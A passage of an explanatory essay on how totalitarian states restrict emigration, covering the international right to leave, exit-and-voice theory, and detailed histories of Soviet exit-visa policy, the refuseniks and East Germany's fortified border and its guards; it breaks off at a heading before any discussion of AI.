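# Emigration barriers in totalitarian states and whether AI could seal a border completely

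## How states stop people leaving, and why

Emigration barriers are the laws, document requirements, fences and threats a state uses to keep its own people from leaving. Most countries focus on controlling who enters. Some authoritarian states have worked at least as hard to control who leaves, especially totalitarian ones, where the rulers try to control nearly all of public and private life. The Soviet Union required its citizens to get permission to go abroad, East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and North Korea does not issue passports to ordinary citizens. People still got out of all three, some with permission, some by evading guards and some by bribing officials. Computers can now do much of the surveillance that guards and informers used to do, which raises the question of whether a ruler could use them to seal a border completely.

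### The right to leave

In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states in Article 13(2) that "Everyone has the right to leave any country, including his own". The Soviet government fought the article and abstained in the vote, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*. The Declaration is not a treaty. The right is binding under Article 12 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which came into force in 1976 and which most states have signed.

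Article 12(3) of the Covenant allows a state to restrict the right to leave, but only through a law, and only where this is needed for national security, public order, public health, morals or other people's rights. The restriction must also fit with the rest of the Covenant. A government can also suspend the right during a proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Suspension is possible because Article 4 does not include the right to leave among the rights that no emergency can override.

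Rulers can use "national security" to justify many kinds of restrictions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, tried to narrow the term in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). It said that a restriction must be the least intrusive one that would achieve its purpose, and that the law may not give officials unlimited discretion. It also said that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The committee counts getting a passport as part of the right to leave, since few people can travel abroad without one.

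The same document lists obstacles that governments put in the way of applicants. Some charge passport fees far above the cost of the service, delay without reason, or demand a supporting letter from an employer or a relative. Others harass applicants, who may lose their jobs or have their children expelled from school. None of these measures forbids anyone to leave, so a government can keep the right to leave in law while making it nearly useless. A count of formal exit controls therefore probably understates the barriers to emigration.

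### Exit and voice

Most writing on the subject uses the terms "exit" and "voice", which the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. He had customers, party members and spouses in mind as well as citizens. He had also been an exile, and Heins (2020) recounts that he realised only much later how deeply this had shaped the theory. Applied to a state, exit means leaving a ruler's territory for good, with or without permission, and voice means trying to change conditions from inside by complaint, protest or opposition.

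In the simplest version of the theory, emigration and protest compete, because people who can leave seldom stay to argue. Hirschman (1993) qualified this after the collapse of East Germany, where emigration and street protest had worked together. Each departure removes a potential protester, but having the option to leave may make people more willing to protest, because they know they can get out if things go wrong.

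Exit can help people under a bad ruler in three ways. First, it can save the person who leaves. This is the core of the standard moral case for allowing exit, which holds that nobody should have to suffer because their state fails to protect their basic rights. Sharp (2023) accepts that case in *The Right to Emigrate* as one part of a larger argument. Second, exit can help those who stay, because a ruler who fears losing people has a reason to treat them better. Third, people who leave can testify abroad about conditions at home. After the 1979 revolution in Iran, for instance, Iranian student groups in Europe and the United States publicised abuses at home and lobbied foreign governments.

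These benefits depend on very different numbers of people being able to leave. One credible witness may be enough for testimony, but citizens gain leverage over a ruler only if many of them can go, because a ruler has little to fear from one departure.

### Why rulers close borders, and why they open them

The simplest reason to close a border is to keep skilled workers. Under Robert Mugabe, so many doctors, teachers and engineers left Zimbabwe that the health service was badly short of staff. To keep its engineers, Syria has required them to work for the state for five years before they can leave. European governments of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, which saw their subjects as a form of national wealth, also discouraged them from leaving.

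Rulers also restrict emigration to keep potential soldiers. After the Napoleonic Wars, Prussian officials worried that emigration would shrink the army's reserves, and by the mid-nineteenth century German states required citizens to get an exit permit, also called an exit visa, before leaving. Eritrea and Singapore limit emigration before national service, and Russia has restricted departures by men drafted to fight in Ukraine.

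States also stop people leaving because of what others might learn. Mass flight is embarrassing, especially for a government that says it has built a better society, so communist governments treated leaving as betrayal. The word "defection" reflects this view, since it means leaving or staying abroad without permission in a way the home state regards as treachery. To protect secrets, officials hold back people who have worked on weapons or in the security services. The more a regime has to hide, the more people know something it wants kept secret. Rulers may also fear that travellers will come home with foreign political ideas.

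Closing the border is expensive, however, and the largest cost is often the loss of remittances, the money that emigrants send home. In Nepal, remittances have amounted to more than a quarter of national income. Sitaula (2025) points out in *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes* that governments without oil revenue to spend on police have a particular reason to let workers leave, since emigration brings in foreign currency and reduces the number of unemployed people at home.

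The other main reason states open a border is to get rid of opponents. In the 1980 Mariel boatlift, some 125,000 Cubans left for the United States. Fidel Castro's government chose several thousand current and former political prisoners to leave, along with about 10,000 protesters who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. In *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) use the term "targeted safety valve" for letting opponents leave while keeping the people the regime needs.

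Michel and colleagues think that opponents are usually less trouble abroad than at home, even though exiles can organise freely. Cuban exiles had money, numbers and American help, but after more than sixty years they had still not brought the government down. Governments also pursue people beyond their borders, and the research organisation Freedom House documented 735 such incidents between 2014 and 2021.

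A dictator can seal the border and still use emigration as a source of money and a safety valve for dissent. A sealed border here means one that almost nobody can cross outward without the ruler's consent. The ruler can still export labourers and expel dissidents, and can do so more selectively, because people the state wants to keep, such as surgeons and conscripts, cannot leave with them.

### How common exit controls are

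By Michel and colleagues' count, about 82% of autocracies fall somewhere between total closure and complete freedom to leave, with North Korea and Eritrea at the closed end. Over the fifteen years or so before their study, about two-thirds of autocracies used exit visas, no-travel lists or other restrictions, typically on passports. Even so, roughly 125 million of the world's 270 million migrants in 2019 came from autocracies, most of them through legal channels.

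A longer data series shows a similar pattern. Sitaula assembled 4,460 country-years (one country in one year) from 120 countries under authoritarian rule between 1946 and 2010, using expert ratings of how free citizens were to travel and emigrate. About 9% of the country-years had the most restrictive rating and 19% the most permissive. On average, controls loosened from the early 1980s, and faster after the Cold War. Yet in 1987, according to Kirkus Reviews, the political scientist Alan Dowty argued that states had never before controlled departure so effectively.

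In Sitaula's statistical model, repression is the strongest predictor of how tightly these regimes restrict emigration. The model compares each country with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as geography. If a country moved from zero to one on the scale for freedom from repression, the model would predict a rise of almost three points on the emigration scale. The tightest and loosest regimes in the data are about six and a half points apart. Regimes that buy off rivals and elites with posts and favours ("co-optation") tend to have looser controls, while those with more income from oil and other fuels tend to have tighter ones.

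The effect of one-person rule is less clear. Borders are tighter where a single leader holds more power, with a coefficient of about −3.5 when the model leaves out repression and about −1 when it includes it. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from repression, which such rulers tend to use heavily. But regimes that a standard dataset classes as "personalist" come out slightly *more* permissive than the rest. Sitaula blames the classification, which puts North Korea among the party regimes. That is a fair point about North Korea, but the sign stays the same in every version of the model that includes the category, so some doubt remains.

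The main finding calls for caution too. Experts working for the same project, Varieties of Democracy, rated both repression and emigration policy, so a country with a brutal reputation may get low marks on both. The data also stop in 2010, before most of the digital surveillance that now matters.

Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia (2024) found in Freedom House's *No Way In or Out* that at least 55 governments restrict movement to punish or control people they see as threats. Travel bans are the most common tactic, used by at least 40 governments (Global Issues, *Nicaragua, China, India among 55 Nations Restricting Freedom of Movement*, 2024). At least 38 refuse, cancel or confiscate passports. Not all 55 lock people in, because the total also covers governments that strip critics of citizenship or deny them consular help, usually when the critics are already abroad. It also includes India,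 which few would call an autocracy. The figures do show how far control has shifted from whole populations to specific people.

### Five stages of an escape

Somebody who leaves without permission has to get through five stages, and rulers have a usual control for each.

1. **Deciding and planning.** The usual controls are informers, surveillance and threats to relatives, which make it dangerous even to ask about a route. Where a legal procedure exists, applying is itself a confession of discontent. During the Mariel boatlift the Cuban authorities organised "acts of repudiation" against applicants, and one man who was a child at the time remembers his teacher telling the class to vandalise the homes of people who wanted to leave.

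2. **Reaching the border.** Here the control is on movement inside the country, through residence registration, travel permits and checkpoints. In Eritrea and North Korea people need official approval to move about, and officials rarely grant it.

3. **Crossing it.** At an official crossing the obstacle is a document check or an exit ban, an order (often an entry in a database) that stops a named person at the border. Venezuelan authorities took the passport of the opposition candidate Freddy Superlano in July 2023 as he was trying to leave. Away from the official crossings there are fences, patrols and sometimes a shoot order, a standing instruction to guards to fire on people who try to cross. Many who cross this way rely on a broker, a paid smuggler who often works by bribing officials.

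4. **Avoiding capture and return.** A person across the line may still be in a country whose police cooperate with the ruler. The control is forced return, which means handing an escapee back to the state he or she fled. Home governments help it along by cancelling passports and by watching exile communities.

5. **Being admitted somewhere.** At this stage the barrier mostly belongs to other states. The right to leave includes a choice of destination only if the destination agrees, as the UN Human Rights Committee concedes, and many countries penalise airlines that carry passengers without the right papers. The ruler benefits without doing anything, since a citizen to whom he has refused a passport will have trouble entering almost anywhere by legal means. East Germans were unusually lucky here, because West Germany gave them entry and citizenship automatically.

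The practical result is much the same for a person trying to leave whether their own state refuses to let them out or every other state refuses to let them in. Some philosophers see no important moral difference between the two cases, though Sharp leaves the question open.

An escapee's overall chance of getting out is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the stages before. If that chance is 90% at each of the five stages, the overall chance is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If the ruler then improves the fence until only one person in a hundred gets across, and changes nothing else, the overall chance falls to about 0.7%. One nearly perfect barrier is therefore enough, provided that everybody has to pass it. Even a flawless fence does not stop a traveller who goes abroad on an official trip and stays there, or one whose broker has bribed the officer at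 the gate.

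## The Soviet Union: permission to leave and the families held back

### Closing the border

The Bolsheviks' first party programme called for the abolition of passports, but they introduced passport controls two months after taking power in 1917. From 1919 anyone who wanted to go abroad needed the approval of the interior commissariat, and the secret police gained a say the following year. Rules issued in 1922 made legal emigration almost impossible, but the state did not yet have enough guards to enforce them along its long frontier. Estimates collected in Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya's *Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* put the number of people who left between 1917 and 1938 at 4 to 5.5 million, most of them in the first few years. By 1928 a special corps of border guards had made even illegal departure very difficult.

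The government then extended its controls to people already abroad and people living far from the border. A 1929 decree ordered that officials who refused to return from foreign postings be executed within 24 hours of capture. In 1932 the government introduced internal passports and the *propiska*, a residence permit tied to one address. Most collective farmers received no internal passport until the 1970s, so they could not easily move to a Soviet city, let alone a foreign one. A would-be escapee therefore faced difficulties before he reached the frontier, because he had no papers to explain his presence in a border district.

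In the mid-1930s the Soviet Union made flight abroad treason, punishable by death, and made the fugitive's relatives liable too. Goble (2018), in *83 Years Ago, Soviets Imposed Death Penalty on Anyone Seeking to Flee*, dates the law to 9 June 1935, though historians usually date the treason decree to June 1934. The decree punished soldiers' families most harshly. Adult relatives who had known of a soldier's plan faced five to ten years in prison, and even those who had known nothing faced five years' exile in Siberia if they had lived with him.

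By the early 1970s the usual penalty for illegal exit was up to three years in prison. Silverstein points out in *Emigration* that the criminal code still allowed fifteen years or death if a court held that the attempt had harmed the country's independence, territory or military power. Prosecutors could choose which charge to bring. Goble is therefore only partly right that the death penalty for flight lapsed after Stalin died in 1953.

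A restricted zone ran along the frontier, in places tens of kilometres deep, and outsiders could enter it only with a pass. Guards also kept a long strip of ploughed and raked earth. The strip did not stop anyone, but patrols could tell from footprints that somebody had crossed, roughly when, and in which direction. On many stretches the strip and its alarm wires lay well back from the border, so a fugitive who had left tracks might still have kilometres to walk while the guards searched for him.

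### Applying to leave

From the late 1960s the Soviet government let some citizens apply to emigrate, but it treated this as a way of reuniting families and never conceded a general right to leave. In practice nationality mattered more than family ties. Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*, counts fifteen Soviet nationalities with a homeland outside the country, but only Jews and Germans had a regular way out. Armenians left in smaller numbers. The state generally did not let Ukrainians, Russians and people from the Baltic republics leave, although they also had relatives in the West.

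In the early 1970s, a Jewish applicant first needed a written invitation from a relative in Israel who promised to support them. An ethnic German applicant needed one from a relative in West Germany. An invitation from a brother in New York usually didn't help, because the state issued exit visas almost exclusively for Israel and West Germany.

The applicant then had to gather the required papers, which Silverstein lists from instructions posted in the Moscow visa office's waiting room. They included an autobiography, a form naming all close relatives at home and abroad, and a reference from the applicant's place of residence. A spouse or parents who were staying behind had to give a statement of consent, which gave them a veto. A letter discussed in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Won't Soviets Let Their People Go?* defended refusing exit visas to adults whose relatives objected, on the grounds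 that children should not abandon ageing parents.

The most dangerous paper was the *kharakteristika*, a detailed reference from the applicant's place of work or study. It had to state that the applicant wanted it to leave the country, and Communist Party officials had to certify it. The applicant's employer or school and the local Party therefore learned of the plan before the visa office received the file.

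Applicants submitted the file to the visa office (OVIR) with a tenth of the exit fee, which the state kept if it refused them. Between 1969 and 1972 the price of an exit visa rose from about $48 to $480. Giving up Soviet citizenship cost another $600, up from $60.

Many refusals cited state secrets, and some applicants had done secret work. For others, the grounds for refusal arose only after they applied. A CIA assessment from July 1985, in the Reagan Library's *Dissidents (21)* folder, reports that the authorities drafted would-be Jewish emigrants into the army and could then refuse them for reasons of "state security".

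People whose applications failed became known as refuseniks. Natan Sharansky applied in the early 1970s, at 25, and was turned down. He then lost his job and worked as a tutor, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Suspect citizens* (2026). The state could prosecute unemployed people for "parasitism". Sharansky's wife Avital had left for Israel in 1974, the day after their wedding, expecting him to follow soon. Instead, a court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1978, and he spent nearly eight years in harsh captivity, according to the Cato Institute.

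Protest brought further penalties. In May 1981 the police arrested two people for demonstrating in Kishinev, and three others lost their jobs, according to *Implementation Report Findings and Recommendations 7 Years After Helsinki*, compiled in 1982 by the CSCE, a US government commission. The report also describes a group that asked only for published emigration rules applying to everybody. In February 1981 the authorities put three of its members in psychiatric hospitals.

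Nobody could tell an applicant how long a refusal would last. About 11,000 refusenik cases were still open when the government began to clear them in 1987, by Salitan's account, and refuseniks made up 77% of that year's Jewish emigrants. Salitan also notes that officials disliked the procedure partly because every family they reunited abroad left other relatives behind, who then had grounds to apply.

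The relatives of people who had already escaped could, in effect, become hostages. The underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events* listed 35 cases in *Right to Leave, Nov '79–Apr '80* (1980). The first concerned A. R. Agapova, a 70-year-old Muscovite who went to Red Square in November 1979. Her son, a sailor, had stayed in Sweden five years earlier, and the authorities would not let his mother, wife and daughter join him.

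### The education tax

In August 1972 the government ordered emigrants to repay the cost of their education. An ordinary graduate owed $14,400, and someone with a candidate's degree, roughly a doctorate, owed $26,400. Silverstein thought it credible that these sums reflected the real cost, since an earlier study had estimated the cost of schooling and university in the United States at about $21,000 per student. But he argued that a state cannot fairly bill people for services it had supplied without conditions. Few Soviet families could have paid such a bill without money from abroad.

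The tax was badly aimed if its purpose was to stop a brain drain. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had assumed that most of the Jews leaving were educated city people. In March 1973 it saw a KGB study which, The Forward reports, found that only 13% had a college education. The largest numbers came from places such as Georgia and the Baltic republics rather than Moscow, Leningrad or Kiev. The pattern was similar in 1975, when Russia proper had nearly 38% of the Soviet Jewish population but supplied only about 8% of the emigrants, according to an American table held by the Reagan Library. The government stopped collecting the tax in spring 1973, after protests in the United States.

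### Did the Jackson–Vanik amendment raise emigration?

The tax helped prompt the best-known foreign attempt to open the Soviet border. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress passed it in December 1974 as part of a trade law that let the president waive the restrictions year by year.

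The table below gives Jewish figures from Tolts's *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2021) beside Salitan's German figures, both in thousands. The Jewish figures include non-Jewish relatives.

| Year | Jews and relatives | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | – |
| 1971 | 13.1 | – |
| 1972 | 31.7 | – |
| 1973 | 34.8 | – |
| 1974 | 20.6 | – |
| 1975 | 13.2 | – |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
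| 1977 | 16.8 | 9.3 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 8.5 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 7.0 |
| 1981 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 1982 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1983 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1984 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1985 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1986 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1987 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| 1988 | 19.0 | 30.1 (nine months) |

Salitan's yearly figures for German emigrants start in 1976. Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya give a total of 64,300 for 1971–80. Subtracting Salitan's figures for 1976–80 leaves roughly 23,000 for 1971–75.

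Figures on Armenian emigration are patchier. Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya give figures of 34,100 emigrants in 1971–80, 6,300 in 1981–86 and 31,700 in 1987–90. The figures for single years are mainly American embassy counts of people bound for the United States, about 1,100 in 1978 and 800 in the first four months of 1979. Hetq's *Armenia* reports that when its journalists asked the Armenian passport office for the Soviet-era files, the office said it had destroyed them.

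Supporters of the amendment credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. They point to the increases after 1975 and the record in 1979. But the first large rise, from about 1,000 to nearly 35,000 a year, came before the amendment passed, and in 1975, its first year as law, emigration was down to 13,200. Shindler, in *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate*, thought in the mid-1970s that the authorities were holding emigration at around 14,000 a year, while Israel was sending invitations at almost three times that rate.

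The peak in 1979 is better evidence that the amendment worked, but the German figures weaken the case. The amendment covered emigration by Germans as much as by Jews, and German emigration fell every year from 1976 to 1985. Perhaps Moscow let Jews go because American politicians cared about Jews in particular. The CIA assessment takes a similar view, suggesting that Moscow may have allowed the increase in 1978 and 1979 to keep progress on arms control and trade possible.

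It is even harder to attribute the fall to the amendment, because its terms did not change. Some accounts blame the collapse of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but an American monitoring group cited in JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* concluded that the leadership had already decided that summer to cut the rate.

Salitan argues that domestic politics drove emigration policy throughout. She says the departure of Jews in the 1970s freed skilled jobs for other nationalities, while a labour shortage in the early 1980s led the state to keep its workers, including the Germans of Kazakhstan. Her explanation fits the German figures better than the American one does. But it is rather flexible, because it uses much the same domestic problems to explain why the leadership raised emigration in one decade and cut it in the next.

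Jackson announced the amendment in October 1972, and even before it passed, the threat of it probably helped to end the education tax. The later figures give little reason to think it raised emigration for long. Emigration recovered in 1987 with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and no president waived the amendment for the Soviet Union until 1990.

Exit visas for Israel also helped people who did not intend to live there, because the Soviet state could not control where emigrants went after they left. They travelled through Vienna, and by 1979 about two-thirds went on from there to countries other than Israel, mainly the United States.

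### Escapes without permission

People without an exit visa had to find another way out, and their options depended heavily on their work. In June 1961 the dancer Rudolf Nureyev was at a Paris airport with the Kirov Ballet, about to fly to London, when officials told him he had to return to Moscow. He asked the French police for protection and stayed. The state had let him travel abroad because it wanted to show him off. The main things that kept performers from defecting on tour were the minders who travelled with the company and the family left at home.

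On 6 September 1976, the pilot Viktor Belenko took off on a training flight in the Soviet Far East and flew his MiG-25, one of the most secret aircraft in the country, to Hakodate in Japan. No fence could have stopped him, but only a small number of carefully selected officers flew such aircraft. His wife and young son stayed behind. The United States admitted Belenko without trouble, but some defectors had more difficulty. *Defectors*, by the historian Erik Scott, says that American officials encouraged displaced Soviet citizens in postwar Germany to seek asylum but took steps to admit only select defectors, mostly those with military or scientific backgrounds, according to a summary in Publishers Weekly.

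Stanislav Kurilov, an oceanographer, had been refused permission to work abroad. In December 1974 he bought a ticket for a cruise from Vladivostok towards the equator. Passengers did not need exit visas because the ship stopped at no foreign ports. He jumped overboard at night near the Philippines and swam for nearly three days, perhaps 100 kilometres, to the island of Siargao. Almost anyone with the money could have bought a ticket, but the organisers presumably counted on hardly anyone being able to swim that far.

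The 1970 hijacking plot came closest to an escape route for people without special privileges. A group made up mostly of Jews, several of whom had already failed to get exit visas, bought every seat on a small plane from Leningrad to Priozersk. They planned to overpower the crew on the ground in Priozersk, leave them behind and have a former military pilot in the group fly the plane to Sweden. The KGB knew of the plan and arrested them on 15 June before they could board. Sixteen people had to share the secret, and more had heard of it, so the plot was far easier to discover than Nureyev's decision at an airport or Kurilov's on a ship's deck.

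A court sentenced two of the plotters to death, but after protests abroad it commuted the sentences to fifteen years in prison. Two others, Yuri Fedorov and Aleksei Murzhenko, were still in prison in December 1981, when the police broke up a demonstration on their behalf. Jewish emigration rose thirteenfold in the year after the trial. The publicity may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

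Neither side understood well why people fled. Governments and newspapers treated each defection as a judgment on communism, but Scott calls the motives "extremely complicated and contradictory" in the University of Kansas' *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023). The state had to guard against people leaving because of ambition, boredom or an unhappy marriage as well as dissent, and none of these motives would necessarily appear in a political file.

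### Finland's returns

Finland sent many Soviet fugitives back, as China later did with North Koreans, so the obvious route to the West, walking across the Finnish border, often failed. Finland had fought two wars against the Soviet Union and shared a long border with it, so its governments took care not to provoke Moscow. In 1974 Aleksandr Shatravka crossed with his brother and two friends. The Finns caught all four and handed them over, and Shatravka spent years in Soviet psychiatric hospitals.

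It was safer to cross Finland unseen and reach Sweden, but this meant travelling several hundred more kilometres without help. Finnish policy in effect moved the Soviet border west to the Swedish one, with little effort from Moscow. Finland did not return everyone, but a person deciding whether to risk crossing the ploughed strip could not know how the Finns would treat him.

### Tsarist habit or communist doctrine?

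According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book, the political scientist Alan Dowty suggests that the Soviet bans owed more to tsarist absolutism than to communist doctrine. This is plausible, because the tsars also used passports to control movement and treated permission to leave as a favour from the ruler. Communist doctrine did not obviously require closed borders, since the Bolsheviks at first wanted to abolish passports and communist Yugoslavia let many of its citizens leave.

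The tsars did not keep people in. Their long borders were hard to patrol, and Harvard University's *Legal Controls on Mobility* describes rulers up to Alexander I offering amnesties to coax emigrants home. Emigration became legal in 1892, but those who left gave up the right to return. About 4.3 million people left the empire between 1861 and 1915. By contrast, Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya count 59,600 emigrants from the Soviet Union in the 22 years after 1948. Closed borders also appeared in communist countries with no tsarist past, such as Cuba and North Korea.

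The idea of exit by permission probably came from tsarist practice, as Dowty argues, but that cannot explain why the Soviet state enforced it so much more thoroughly. The state owned nearly every workplace and home, which let it punish applicants in ways the tsars could not, and it planned its economy on the assumption that workers would stay. Its leaders also doubted that workers would stay if given the choice. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, later said of relaxing controls, "We were scared, really scared." He feared a flood that the leadership could not contain.

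### The 1991 law

By 1990 the leadership had largely stopped trying to contain emigration. The authorities issued 452,262 exit permits that year, compared with 36,366 in 1980. Most still went to Jews, Germans and other minorities with somewhere to go, so Soviet citizens did not yet have a general right to leave.

In May 1991 the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, passed a law guaranteeing citizens of every nationality the freedom to travel and emigrate, though the state could still refuse people who had access to state secrets. After the failed coup that August, emigration became free in practice, but Russia did not formally abolish exit visas until 1993, according to Window on Eurasia (2021). The 1991 law took effect on 1 January 1993, just over a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

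## East Germany: the fortified border and the guards who manned it

### The way out through Berlin

East Germany lost people on a scale that the Soviet Union never allowed after the 1920s. According to *Fluchtbewegung (1950-1963)*, from German History in Documents and Images, about 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961. That was roughly 15% of the 1949 population. The Western figures in the same collection's *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik (1961-1990)* never fall below 129,000 a year in this period and peak at 331,390 in 1953, the year of a failed workers' uprising. But East German officials counted about 546,000 arrivals from the West between 1951 and 1960, so the net loss was smaller.

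In May 1952 East Germany fortified its border with West Germany. Berlin stayed open for another nine years because the government could not close it alone. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still shared responsibility for the city, and people moved between its sectors on foot or by local train. Tens of thousands lived in one half and worked in the other. Closing the sector border risked a confrontation with the Western powers, and Moscow did not agree to it until the summer of 1961. Much of the region's rail traffic also ran through West Berlin until the East Germans finished a line around it.

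Someone who wanted to leave could travel to East Berlin, change to a local train and get off in the West. The police searched trains into the city for passengers with suspicious amounts of luggage, but they could not stop everybody with a plausible reason to visit the capital.

Police and soldiers closed the sector border with barbed wire on the night of 12–13 August 1961, and concrete soon followed. Escapes fell sharply but did not stop at once. The Ministry for State Security (the Stasi, or secret police) counted 9,389 people who fled between the closure and the end of the year. Its investigators could not establish how more than 7,000 of them had got out (MfS 1962). Some had used official privileges, among them 80 doctors who drove into West Berlin on their vehicle permits just after the closure.

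### The border in about 1980

The border with West Germany ran for almost 1,400 kilometres. The state added layers of fortification over three decades, and by about 1980 a person on foot would have met them in the following order.

1. **The restricted zone.** This was a belt about five kilometres deep that nobody could enter without a permit. The authorities had deported residents they thought unreliable and expected the rest to report strangers. In the village of Kella the mayor boasted in 1967 that local civilians had made nearly two-thirds of that year's border arrests.

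2. **The signal fence.** It stood 500 to 1,000 metres from the border and was only two metres high. Touching or cutting its low-voltage wires set off an alarm, so its job was to tell the guards where to go. It often malfunctioned.

3. **The guarded strip.** Beyond the signal fence were watchtowers, bunkers and dogs on long running cables, with floodlights in many places. A concrete patrol road let guards drive quickly to an alarm. Next to it lay a six-metre strip of raked earth, copied from the Soviet border.

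4. **The ditch.** It had a steep, concrete-faced western side and stopped vehicles. A person on foot could climb out of it.

5. **The outer fence.** This was three to four metres of sharp steel mesh, with holes too small for most fingers and a lower edge sunk in the ground. Minefields lay along parts of it, and some stretches carried self-firing devices, which went off when somebody disturbed a wire.

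The far side of the fence was still East German territory. An escapee might have to cross up to 500 metres of cleared ground, in view of the towers, before reaching West Germany. Around West Berlin, the state built similar layers of fortification in a much narrower strip.

People who lived inside the restricted zone had a large advantage in escaping. The Stasi managed to reconstruct how 1,946 people had crossed into West Germany in 1961, and 61% of them lived in the zone. Residents had no checkpoint to pass on the way to the border, and nobody was surprised to see them there.

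### Controlling the guards

The border troops had up to 50,000 men at their peak, all of them better placed to escape than the people they were guarding against. About half were conscripts. The army rejected men who had close relatives in the West, practised a religion or came from families with a record of dissent. It also posted guards away from their home districts so they would not know the local people or terrain.

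Guards worked in twos or threes and had orders to stay within sight of each other. A guard learned only at the start of his shift who his partner would be, and officers kept friends and roommates apart. If one man fled, the other had to shoot him without warning. The Stasi recruited about one officer in ten and one enlisted man in thirty as informers, so two guards who both wanted to leave had good reason not to tell each other.

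Guards received the order to shoot partly in writing and partly through training. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) cites a September 1962 decision by the National Defence Council, the party leadership's military committee, that required guards to arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, "annihilate" them. Officers repeated the instruction before each shift.

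In a case from 1984, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, described the steps guards had been taught. They were to call to the fugitive, try to reach him on foot, fire a warning shot and then aim single shots at his legs. If none of this worked, they were to keep firing until he stopped, even if it killed him.

The published law, the State Borders Act of 1982, called the use of firearms the most extreme measure of force and told guards to preserve life where possible and to give first aid. But guards paid more attention to what happened to their colleagues. Two guards who shot Lutz Schmidt dead at the Berlin Wall in February 1987 received medals, a few days' leave and 300 marks. When a fugitive got across, the military prosecutor investigated the guards on duty. A guard who hesitated therefore risked his own freedom, and his partner would have seen him hesitate.

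In May 1969 a soldier named Jürgen Lange watched his superior, a non-commissioned officer, run for the West and decided not to fire. Knowing what would happen to him, Lange fled ten minutes later. In the West he learned that the officer had sabotaged Lange's rifle before running.

### The guards who left

The best-known deserter, Conrad Schumann, fled before most of these controls existed. He was a 19-year-old riot policeman from Saxony, and on 15 August 1961, two days after the border closed, he was guarding a corner of Bernauer Strasse where the barrier was still a low coil of barbed wire. People on the western side shouted to him to come over. He pressed the wire down, waited until the other guards were looking elsewhere, then jumped over it and ran to a waiting West Berlin police van. A photograph of him in mid-air was published around the world. He settled in Bavaria and worked in a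 car factory. He found it hard to feel at home with his family in Saxony even after the Wall came down, and he killed himself in 1998.

Many others followed him. In 1961 the authorities arrested 124 soldiers and policemen for planning to desert, equal to 17% of the number who had succeeded, according to the same MfS report. That implies about 730 successful desertions in one year, though not all by border guards. The MfS blamed careless selection. It found that 117 of the deserters were in touch with close relatives in the West, and that commanders had kept 54 in the front line despite knowing they had been punished before.

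A common estimate is that about 2,500 guards escaped between 1961 and 1989 and about 5,500 tried and failed. Most of the successful escapes must have come early, because the later yearly figures are tiny. An analysis by the Ministry for State Security (MfS) from the late 1970s lists eight successful desertions by border troops in one year and ten the year before. In 1986 there were 14, and according to the MfS, six of those men had first shot, disarmed, knocked down or locked up a fellow guard.

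The controls worked very well by this measure, but they did not make the guards loyal. The late-1970s analysis records eight border troops who got across and only six whom the Stasi caught first. In the rest of the armed forces, one man succeeded and 32 failed. A guard who decided to escape was already armed and at the fence, so the state's main defence was to keep him from making that decision.

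Service on the border also harmed guards in ways that desertion figures don't show. Staadt estimates in *Suizide in den Grenztruppen* that at least 400 to 500 border police and soldiers killed themselves between 1949 and 1989, though their reasons were not always connected with their duties.

### How many people got across

The table shows how many people got through the border fortifications each year. The figures come from German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* and exclude people who escaped through other countries or left with permission.

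| Year | Crossings | Year | Crossings | Year | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 8,507 | 1971 | 832 | 1981 | 298 |
| 1962 | 5,761 | 1972 | 1,245 | 1982 | 283 |
| 1963 | 3,692 | 1973 | 1,842 | 1983 | 228 |
| 1964 | 3,155 | 1974 | 969 | 1984 | 192 |
| 1965 | 2,329 | 1975 | 673 | 1985 | 160 |
| 1966 | 1,736 | 1976 | 610 | 1986 | 210 |
| 1967 | 1,203 | 1977 | 721 | 1987 | 288 |
| 1968 | 1,135 | 1978 | 461 | 1988 | 590 |
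| 1969 | 1,193 | 1979 | 463 | | |
| 1970 | 901 | 1980 | 424 | | |

About 199,000 people left East Germany in 1960. By 1970, after the state had begun to rebuild the border with stronger fences and patrol roads, fewer than a thousand a year were getting through, and by 1985 the number had fallen to 160. Escapes rose temporarily in 1972 and 1973, probably because a new agreement on road traffic to West Berlin made it easier to smuggle people out by car. The fortifications only partly explain the later decline, because from the mid-1970s more people applied for permission to leave instead of risking the fence.

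### Where attempts failed

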